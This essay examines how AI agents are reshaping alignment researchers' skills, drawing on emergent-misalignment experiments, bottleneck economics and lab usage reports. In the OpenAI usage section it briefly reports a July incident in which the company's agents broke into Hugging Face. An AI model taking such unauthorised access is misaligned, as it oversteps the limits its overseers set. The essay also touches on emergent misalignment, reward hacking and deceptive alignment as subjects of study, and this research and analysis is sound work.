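# How AI coding and research assistants change the skills alignment researchers need

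## What alignment researchers do and what AI assistants now do for them

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when those systems do not. Some of this work is theoretical and produces proofs and conceptual arguments. In empirical work, researchers experiment on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training a model in a particular way, questioning it, and measuring how it behaves. They study, for instance, whether people can supervise a model that outperforms them, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and what happens inside models deliberately trained to misbehave.

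Since 2024, alignment researchers have handed a growing share of their work to AI models, which now write experiment code, search the literature, run experiments and draft reports. Anyone who trains or hires alignment researchers, or hopes to become one, therefore needs to know which human skills the work still requires and whether people will keep learning them. The answer varies by part of the job.

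### The six phases of research work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the job into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, took its model from a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. That database is too coarse for this purpose. One of the tasks it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. OpenAI used the new taxonomy a few months later to sort its own researchers' use of AI, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) glosses the six phases roughly as follows:

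- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, people have little or no part in it. The raters call these scores subjective. The list describes a frontier AI company, so some entries, such as maintaining a large computing cluster, have no counterpart in a small alignment project, though the phases apply reasonably well.

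### A small project from question to write-up

In early 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Fine-tuning here means training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Many follow-up experiments came next. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a half-joking post from August 2025, describes one that took an afternoon and is small enough to trace from start to finish.

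*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) reports that models trained on medical disinformation, lies, or reward hacking (scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose) tend to prefer unpopular music and art. Woodruff then tested the reverse by training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes, and the model gave misaligned answers to the original emergent misalignment paper's questions 15.9% of the time. The decision about what to test next came out of a comment thread, where one reader wondered whether anything does not cause emergent misalignment and another proposed finding out by training a model on harmless answers about excrement.

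Picking that question took research judgment, which is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, pick the next step, decide which results to trust and drop dead ends. Researchers often call it research taste, and Nanda's *My Research Process* (2025) lists fast, gut-level intuition as one of its ingredients. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment at all. When experts predict this badly, it can be worth spending an afternoon on an experiment that tests an odd question.

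Next, at the design stage, the author chose Claude 4 Sonnet to write the training answers, because a model with no known misalignment could not pass on a hidden bad trait through its data. The author asked Claude for 250 lines in an exact file format, gave five examples, and ruled out harmful or misleading content. Writing this request was a small exercise in specification, which means stating a task, its constraints and its test of success precisely enough for another person or an AI model to carry it out.

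Building and running the experiment required engineering skill, the ability to write, run, debug and maintain the software that experiments need. Claude produced 203 examples after a couple of nudges, and the author kept 200. Claude also wrote essentially all the code. The author fine-tuned a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, with default settings, then put the eight questions from the original paper to the trained and untrained models 200 times each. GPT-4.1 mini scored every answer for harmfulness and coherence, and the author discarded the incoherent ones. Engineering skill includes both producing code and understanding it, and with Claude writing the code, the author could have a working experiment without understanding how the code worked.

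The project ran into trouble in the analysis. Harmful answers were rare, but the fine-tuned model gave them much more often than the original model, and the author concluded that "pretty much anything" can trigger the effect. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the original paper, replied in the comments that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself make 1–2% of answers to these questions misaligned. He suggested a comparison with a model trained on similar questions with ordinary answers. The author ran that control, and it produced fewer harmful answers, which supports the basic finding.

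But the author also noticed that the two training runs had started at different losses. Loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the training text. It began at about 6 for the excrement data and about 3 for the control, and ended near 1 for both. So training had changed the first model two to three times as much as the second, which might explain some of the difference in harmfulness. Another commenter pointed out that Betley and colleagues had already found datasets that do not cause misalignment, including secure code, so "pretty much anything" was too strong.

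All of this is verification, which means checking that code, data and analysis do what a researcher says they do and support the stated conclusion. Nanda reports that one of the most common reasons for dismissing a paper is a simple, boring explanation that its authors never tested, and guesses that at least half of papers are nearly useless for lack of scepticism. It would be unfair to blame Claude for the missing control, since people left out controls long before they had AI to help them. But Woodruff's project, done in a research fellowship under a mentor, included a matched dataset of *popular* tastes from the start, so it could separate the effect of unpopularity from the effect of expressing any preference at all.

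The rest was communication. Evans found the box plot hard to read. The scoring model had rounded its scores to multiples of five and most answers got the same low score, so the boxes had collapsed into lines. The author switched to a scatter plot and added the control.

Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, first published in February 2024, before AI could do the building, gives rough weights for what made a collaborator successful. Getting ideas to work quickly counted for 70% (45 points for speed of implementation and 25 for the ability to make things work), driving the project's direction for 20%, and clear communication for 5%. The remainder varied by person. As an example of excellent speed, Perez describes a collaborator who discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked. These are one supervisor's weights for one highly experimental kind of research.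 Perez weighted execution even more heavily for beginners, since their supervisor often set the direction.

### From code completion to parallel agents

Alignment researchers have their own reason to want AI help, because AI also speeds up the development of more capable AI. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that safety work must either gain from AI fast enough to keep up with that development or slow it down.

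In 2024, AI assistants helped alignment researchers mostly through code completion and chat. Hughes and Perez described their tools in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (January 2025). Their main one was Cursor, a code editor that completes lines as the user types, rewrites highlighted passages on request and answers questions in a side panel. They already considered such tools essential. For literature they listed Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose and cites its sources, and exa, which searches the web by meaning. For writing they listed a grammar checker. They had also tried Devin, an early coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input). It cost $500 a month and once got stuck on the wrong version of Python. In this period AI took over typing, looking things up and polishing prose, while researchers still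 assembled and ran the experiments.

Coding agents became usable for small experiments during 2025. In a comment under Neel Nanda's April 2025 post *How I think about my research process*, a reader described getting an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run a variation of the emergent misalignment experiment. The reader gave the agent a link to the original code and a short instruction to leave certain examples out of the training data. The agent succeeded only after the reader also gave it a page of standing rules, drawn mainly from advice on how to do research, and the reader added that the method did not yet work for a brand-new project. Researchers also used AI for drafting. Nanda gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a long voice memo and a large amount of earlier writing, and credited it as co-author of the post. By August, Claude could write nearly all the code for the afternoon project described above.

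In 2026, researchers began to run many agents at once. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that a first answer to a research question now came "basically for free, in terms of human effort". Interconnects' *Get Good at Agents* describes planning with one model, implementing with another, and directing several agents in parallel. *A Scalable Workflow for Herding AI Agents Toward Your Goals* recommends having a main agent manage the work by dividing it among other agents, which follow written specifications.

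*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) gives the fullest account of a working day. The researcher jots an idea in a notes channel, turns it into a concrete experiment and hands it to an agent, which runs the experiment on a rented processor and writes a report. The researcher reads and edits the report, thinks, and starts again, running several of these loops at once. Delegation means handing over a specified task in this way, and it includes deciding whether to hand the task over.

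In that account, the person's remaining work is mostly setting up the agent's tasks and reviewing the results. Reviewing takes more of the author's time than anything else. When a complicated result matters, the author asks for a single short program that reproduces the main effect and reads all of it. The author checks most exploratory results only for major errors until something else depends on them. On setup, Anthropic's *Long-running Claude* advises scientists who leave agents running for long periods to spend most of their time writing the instructions.

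Researchers have delegated planning to AI assistants less than any other part of their work. OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote in August 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical coding session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

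### Three claims about skills

Some skills may be losing value, practised researchers may be losing skills they once had, and newcomers may never acquire them. People who worry about these changes often treat the three claims as one, and an agent writing the experiment code seems to support them all, but each can be true without the others. For example, a researcher may keep a skill that nobody needs any more, or lose one that is needed more than before. The second case matters more. Forgetting how to write a routine training script does little harm as long as agents write such scripts reliably, but researchers who can no longer spot a missing control will publish wrong results.

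Whether a skill is losing value depends on how much it still adds to research once everyone has agents. A later reader of Perez's post asked whether its advice on speed still held now that anyone with an agent can iterate quickly, and suggested that the hard part had become keeping direction and extracting the useful insight. That argument is reasonable but untested. A proper test would give the same agents to people with different levels of engineering skill and compare the results that survive checking. If the weaker engineers did as well as the stronger ones, engineering skill would have lost value for that kind of project. Changes in work tests, the sample tasks that employers and training programmes use to assess applicants, would show only what employers believe. The share of code that agents write is weak evidence, because writing code could lose value while understanding it gains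 value.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Detecting it requires testing the same researchers at intervals with the tools switched off. Showing that they finish sooner with an agent doesn't rule it out, since a person can get faster with a tool while getting worse without it. Coding agents have also been in everyday use for only a short time, so an early test that found no decline would not be very reassuring.

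The claim about newcomers concerns skill formation, or learning a skill for the first time, which can fail when a tool does the practice work. The cleanest evidence would come from randomly assigning learners to work with or without AI and then testing all of them unaided. Job and programme data help answer a related question, whether anyone still gives newcomers apprenticeship tasks, the small, well-defined pieces of work that teach them the trade. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* is practically a list of such tasks, such as merging two of the original datasets to see what happens or regenerating one of them with a different model. These tasks closely resemble the variation that an agent ran from a short instruction in 2025. Papailiopoulos also said that he used to run the quick first test of an idea clumsily himself or ask a student to do it.

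Newcomers may get more than coding practice from those tasks. Nanda thinks people learn to set direction by trying things, predicting what will happen and seeing where they were wrong, and that a mentor speeds this up. If so, newcomers who no longer run the small experiments lose some of their training in judgment too. But agents could also speed up that training, since newcomers who use them can see many more of their predictions fail in a month. OpenAI reports that attendance fell at the office hours where several of its teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Junior staff may now be learning less from experienced colleagues, or they may simply get stuck less often, and we can't tell which from attendance figures.

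## How automating part of research changes which skills matter

The claim that some skills are losing value usually rests on an argument about bottlenecks. When agents speed up one part of a job and leave the rest alone, the rest takes up most of the remaining time, and people who are good at it become more valuable. The arithmetic is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and explains why adding processors to a computer helps less and less. If a share f of the work goes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

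1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s gets, this factor never exceeds 1/(1 − f).

### A worked example

Before agents, a researcher on a hypothetical 100-hour project might spend 60 hours writing code and running experiments and 40 on research judgment. Doing the coding and experiments twice as fast would cut the project to 70 hours, so the researcher would get 1.43 times as much done. Halving the time spent on judgment would cut it to 80 hours, or 1.25 times as much done. Speed at coding and running experiments is therefore more valuable in this example, which fits the heavy weight Perez put on fast implementation in early 2024.

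If agents make coding and running experiments ten times faster for everyone, the 60 hours shrink to 6 and the project takes 46. Doubling that speed would then save 3 hours and raise output by about 7%, while halving the 40 hours of judgment would save 20 hours and raise output by about 77%.

This result depends on the assumptions that coding and judgment can be separated, that checking the agents' work takes no effort, and that judgment isn't itself automated. All three are at least partly false.

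### When coding and judgment are not separable

The formula assumes that research needs coding and judgment in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra judgment to match. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, tested this against a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the proportions were fixed and coding had taken half of people's time, code output could at most have doubled. So either people have found ways to substitute extra code for some judgment, or much of the extra code is worth little.

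Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0 the recipe is fixed and Amdahl's formula holds. Kwa argues that σ at Anthropic is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that agents make an hour of coding more than 23 times as productive and that contributors now spend under 17% of their time on it. Kwa's type of model gives these results for the invented project, once agents have already made coding ten times faster:

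| σ | Gain from doubling coding speed again | Gain from halving judgment time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's formula) | 7% | 77% |
| 0.5 (Kwa's lower bound) | 22% | 56% |
| 1 | 52% | 32% |

In the last row, coding speed is worth exactly as much as it was before agents. So the argument that value has moved to judgment holds only if σ is below 1, and Kwa's estimate doesn't establish that. Kwa points out that time records would help, because σ is close to 1 if Anthropic's staff still spend about the same share of their hours on coding as before, and lower if that share has fallen.

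The eightfold figure is also shaky. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI-written code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may have very little value. That would leave an increase of around 2.5 times, which is possible even with a fixed recipe if coding used to take 60% of the time. Kwa's examples of barely useful code at METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. This may be less wasteful than it sounds, because a researcher who can easily redo an analysis has less need to guess whether the result will hold up.

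Doing one task can also make a person better at the next. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day coding and half debugging until an AI model takes over the coding. If the programmer debugs code they didn't write half as fast as their own, debugging now fills the whole day and the model has saved no time. Trammell's paper, *Workflows and Automation*, concludes that automating the first few tasks in a cluster of tasks like this adds little or nothing, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more.

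Experiments and research judgment are probably linked in a similar way. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that in most fields the hard part is finding the right question, but grants in a footnote that researchers often get new ideas while running experiments, and that it is often hard to judge an idea before trying to implement it. If so, the judgment in the example took only 40 hours partly because of the 60 hours of work before it.

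Quality matters as well as speed. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole product. In their model, workers use the time they save to do the remaining tasks better. Good judgment also mostly improves quality, because it helps researchers pick better projects more than it helps them decide faster. If one researcher's projects succeed twice as often as another's, that researcher still gets twice as much done when both use agents, but the absolute gap grows because each completes more projects.

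Finally, part of the 60 hours is spent waiting for experiments to run, and agents can't speed up a training run much. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* lists computing power and running time among the limits that researchers named in interviews. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) roughly estimates that if a company's staff did everything four times faster, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times faster, largely because computing power wouldn't grow to match. These limits matter less for many alignment experiments, which are small. Where they do matter, judgment becomes more valuable, because choosing experiments well can partly make up for running them slowly, as *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* notes.

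### When checking takes time

In the example, the researcher accepted the agents' work unread. If reading and testing it takes 20 hours, the project takes 66 hours, and the agents multiply output by 1.52 instead of 2.17. Doubling coding speed again would then add 5% to output, halving the checking time would add 18%, and halving the judgment time would add 43%. Faster judgment still helps most, but faster checking now adds almost four times as much output as faster coding.

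*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) cites data on thousands of software developers showing that they proposed more changes with AI assistance, but that review times rose by up to 91% and overall delivery stayed flat.

Researchers disagree about how fast checking grows with the size of a task. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, assumes that a person must inspect a fixed fraction of an agent's output, so a task twice as big needs twice the checking. Errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In Liang's model, better agents reduce the human effort per step, possibly by a lot, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the task's size.

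Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume instead that when an agent does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last one. Reviewing a report then takes the same effort whether the agent only wrote it or also ran the analysis behind it. Checking only the last step might be enough for a routine business report. But someone who reads only the write-up of an experiment can easily miss a fault in the training data three steps back, so Liang's assumption seems closer to the truth for research. The exception, which Liang allows for, is work that a computer can check, such as code with good tests or a formal proof.

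Demirer and colleagues also show that it can be worth giving an agent a step that a person does better. If the agent does the steps on either side, bringing in a person adds a check or some manual work. They found some evidence of this in practice, as similar steps were more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. So people won't necessarily keep the parts of research they are best at.

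### When models take over judgment too

If models also made the judgment ten times faster, the project would take 10 hours, and the gains would return to what they were before agents, 1.43 times for faster coding and 1.25 times for faster judgment. Human skill would then matter only for work that people still did themselves or did better than the models.

The researchers interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* all expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. Agents already draft analyses, so automation has begun to extend beyond coding and debugging. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* acknowledges that nobody really knows how to train taste, but predicts that companies will try, using reinforcement learning on the whole process from idea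 to result. They have good reason to, since taste is valuable in every field.

Research judgment is harder to train into models than coding because code can be tested within minutes, while a research direction may take years to prove its worth. In alignment, nobody can safely test a technique on a superintelligent system to see whether it works. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only this last step is unusually hard to check, and that other fields also train researchers without waiting decades to learn whether their work mattered. That seems right for ordinary projects but is less reassuring for choosing which threats to study. Only direct tests of models' judgment can show how good it has become.

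### Is engineering skill losing its value?

David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026) applies the bottleneck argument to alignment and draws blunt conclusions about whom to hire and fund. Africa, whose team both does alignment research and makes grants, divides the work into four kinds:

- Specified execution, such as running a set of benchmarks on a new model or implementing a published method.
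- Open-ended technical work within one field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users.
- Formalisation, which turns a vague worry into a precise question. One example is defining "deceptive alignment", roughly a model's pretence of sharing its developers' goals, so exactly that a test for it measures the right thing.
- Strategic judgment about which research directions deserve people's time.

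Africa expects agents to take over a kind of work sooner when its results are easy to check, the task is well specified, feedback comes fast, training data is plentiful and the work draws on few fields. Africa therefore expects well-specified execution to be automated first, and expected this to be nearly complete within 6 to 12 months. Africa thinks most research agendas are stuck at formalisation, and researchers on three of the five agendas under discussion reported that they had not found the right precise questions. Africa expects AI to help with this as a sparring partner, perhaps doubling what people can do, but does not expect a larger jump within 18 months. Africa therefore recommends no longer hiring and funding mainly for execution, and instead spending the money on senior researchers with good taste and on tools that let them use agents well.

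Africa can cite several benchmark results for the execution half of this argument, but calls the quantitative evidence for the formalisation half "Thin!" Execution also still takes some human effort. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Africa also reports the view that in machine learning, trying many things can replace intuition fairly well, which would raise σ and reduce the premium on judgment. Africa admits that taste might be little more than reasoning and search, in which case models could acquire it suddenly.

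A different objection is that "execution" lumps together producing code and understanding it. Agents make it easy to turn a settled design into a working program. But researchers still need to understand what the program does to the data, what it assumes, and how it could return a plausible but wrong number, because they use that understanding to write specifications and verify results.

In the excrement experiment, the author left the coding to Claude but spotted the mismatched losses and saw why they weakened the comparison. This required knowing what a loss is and what a large drop in it implies, but not writing any code. Somebody with the same knowledge could have specified a better-matched control at the start. The researchers interviewed in 2024 made the related point that needing to know implementation details closely might hold automation back. Some employers seem to agree, judging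 by the practitioners in *Coding With AI* (2025) who would rather test job applicants on reviewing code than on writing it.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that agents can now do everything people want from code review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge through a team, at lower cost than human reviewers. It describes having people approve agent-written code as an unstable halfway stage that gives an appearance of assurance but slows delivery. Part of its evidence is that agents solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from popular Python libraries.

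But those tasks come with tests that define success. An experiment usually has no such test, because nobody knows the right answer in advance, and code without bugs can still test the wrong thing. Alignment researchers also often study whether a model is trustworthy, so they can't assume that a similar model will check their evidence honestly. *The End of Code Review* is probably right that people will stop hunting for ordinary bugs line by line, and that skill may come to matter as little as typing speed. It will be harder to do without understanding the experiment that the code runs. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes one way to work without reading the code, which is to check a written specification against the existing source code repeatedly until no new problems turn up, and only then let the agent write. The paper is a single case study of a change across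 189 files, and the method still depends on someone knowing what the specification should contain.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

If understanding keeps its value, people still have to acquire it, and many of today's researchers did so by writing the code themselves. Bainbridge described the same problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In Bainbridge's account, designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

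Operators need more skill to take over from automation than to run a plant normally, because they take over when something has gone wrong. But automation has removed the practice that kept them skilled. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warned that after a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner.

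Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also argued that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so people can't learn it from classroom teaching without practice. Most operators in the early 1980s had run their plants by hand before automation, and some people worried that the new systems depended on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

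Bainbridge also finds it ironic that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise on a real fault.

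Not all of this carries over to research. Much of Bainbridge's concern was with emergencies, and she ends the paper by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time. A researcher who doubts a result can stop, rerun the experiment and spend a week reading the code. But a badly designed experiment doesn't set off an alarm, as a failing plant usually does.

Bainbridge's point about knowledge is the one that applies best to research. Senior researchers who do well with agents today learned to do research without them, so their success is poor evidence of how people who start now will do. Bainbridge also observed that operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A researcher who checks on several agents in turn may never get that feel for any one experiment.

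Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, the training should teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. A research group could do something similar by having newcomers build a few experiments themselves, including some with planted errors, though work would be slower in the meantime.

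Whether automating a task is worth the lost practice depends partly on how much people keep learning without that practice. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers gain skill from the tasks they do and later become managers. When people have a high capacity to learn, the economy can settle into either of two stable states, one with more learning than the other. Cheaper automation makes people better off in the high-learning state and worse off in the low-learning one.

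## Usage records from AI laboratories and scientists

Kwa proposed using time records to find out how far value has moved from coding to judgment. AI companies now publish similar data. OpenAI and Anthropic have searched the logs of their own coding agents to see which tasks staff delegate, and have surveyed and interviewed the staff. Both have also studied how academic scientists use their products. Neither company tested anyone's skills, so their only evidence on deskilling is self-reported.

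### OpenAI's researchers in 2026

OpenAI published the first of two reports on its own researchers in September 2026. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. To see what these researchers used agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases and measured each share in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs.

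High-level planning remained a tiny share of tokens, but token counts measure it poorly. Planning would look small even if researchers consulted an agent about every decision, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence while the code for the next project takes thousands of tokens. Direct tests, such as Anthropic's test of how well models choose a project's next step, are better evidence of whether agents can plan.

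As agents provided more technical help, OpenAI found that attendance at office hours dropped and researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. It knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone instead. Staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Knowing how to fix a broken setup used to make an engineer valuable to a whole team, and these findings are some of the clearest evidence that this skill has become less scarce.

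Agents' total running time has also grown substantially. It was below the staff's total working time until June 2026, but by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's second report, from November, puts the figure at 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, which is about 46 hours, or roughly two agents running around the clock. More than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Running time does not measure how useful the work is, since an agent can spend all night on a wrong lead.

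Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person. For the November report, it changed its method to measure success without human intervention. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks this way in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. About two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks therefore still failed or needed a person's help, which fits the frequent interventions OpenAI reported in September.

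The rise may be due to better agents, but OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Testing October's agents on March's tasks would separate the two explanations. In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If many of those were open-ended analyses, the published rates mostly cover work that is easy to check, which Africa expected agents to take over first.

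The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run models and serve them to users. Writing that code still needs skilled engineers, but most small alignment projects involve little of it, so researchers on those projects may be able to delegate more of their engineering than the average OpenAI researcher can.

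OpenAI also surveyed 101 staff about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the headcount answer implies that agents multiply each person's output by about 1.67, because 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are guesses.

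In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI output. When OpenAI asked about certain ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people with them. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. These accounts weaken the view that judgment will stay human more than the tiny share of planning tokens supports it.

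OpenAI's September report doesn't separate alignment researchers from their colleagues. The November report tracks safety and alignment as a research area, and estimates that contributions to it, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September. This was the largest absolute rise of any research area OpenAI tracked. The company links it to new hires, to staff who moved into safety work, and to the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The rise therefore reflects where people worked, and doesn't show how much agents helped them.

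### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) studied skills more directly in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August of that year. The best models then available were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the results describe an early stage of working with agents.

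On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. The company's records offer some support for these reported gains, as engineers merged 67% more code changes per day when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. But respondents were reporting on their employer's product under their own names, and METR has found that experienced developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

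Part of the gain came from extra work. Respondents estimated that 27% of what they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included dashboards, documentation, small repairs and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. Easier exploration could matter more to a researcher than finishing planned work sooner, but extra output can also include things nobody needed.

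The time savings were uneven. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to debug and clean up its code or work out what it did. This is a practical example of Trammell's problem of debugging unfamiliar code. Anthropic suggests that the people who saved time may have been those who gave Claude tasks they could check quickly.

More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken this to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs a light check. In the interviews, people said they delegated tasks that were easy to verify, self-contained, boring or low-stakes, and kept high-level design and anything that required taste. One considered throwaway research code low-stakes and sent it straight to Claude, which makes sense when the code only helps someone explore but is riskier when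 it produces a number that ends up in a paper.

The logs show staff handing over harder tasks and stepping in less often within six months:

| Claude Code sessions at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input, on average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of sessions spent building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
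| Share spent designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Anthropic's sample of sessions can show changes in the mix of work but not in the total amount. "Planning" here means planning code, which is narrower than deciding what to research.

People's skills became broader. Engineers who normally worked behind the scenes built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualisations. When one engineer's interface impressed the company's designers, the engineer told them that Claude had made it. A person can therefore gain a new capability without gaining the skill behind it. That may be enough for a chart whose faults are visible, but it is less safe when the user can't recognise a bad answer. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and needed experience to see the danger.

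Several interviewees thought they were getting less practice at their core skills. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant to the problem but teach the engineer how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't learn this. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" could usually tell what a right answer should look like, but thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to reach that point.

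Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", which is essentially Bainbridge's worry about plant operators applied to people who supervise Claude. One interviewee worried less about being unable to do the tasks alone than about being unable to use AI safely for them. Some engineers occasionally worked without Claude to maintain their skills. Others weren't worried, including one who was sure their skills were declining but thought they could recover them if necessary. Nobody tested whether that engineer could recover those skills, or whether the people who believed they had kept their skills were right.

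Employees also began taking their questions to Claude first. One estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to it, although about half of the people interviewed said that collaboration within their team hadn't changed. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. This is a senior colleague's impression, and we would need evidence from the juniors themselves to know how losing those conversations affects their training.

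The logs separate alignment researchers from other staff, but the survey and interviews don't, so they can't show whether people who study untrustworthy models are more cautious about delegating to one. In the logs, the Alignment & Safety team used 7.5% of its Claude Code sessions to build front ends, the parts of software that users see, often to visualise data. That was the highest share of any team, narrowly ahead of the group that trains models after pretraining. Better displays can help an alignment researcher read more of a model's answers and notice something odd. The pretraining team used 54.6% of its sessions to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

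Anthropic's practice has changed greatly since then. The eightfold increase in merged code that Kwa examined dates from the second quarter of 2026. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task under supervision, roughly level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The estimate weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

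A person may be able to delegate a tenth of their work in small pieces while Claude leads almost none of the larger tasks, so comparing these figures with the 2025 survey doesn't show that delegation fell to under 1% by February and then recovered. The August figure suggests that Claude has moved on to larger pieces of work, which makes the 2025 interviews a poor guide to how much people can hand over today. The worries about practice may be more relevant now, since people who delegate whole tasks have fewer reasons to work on the code themselves.

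### Academic scientists

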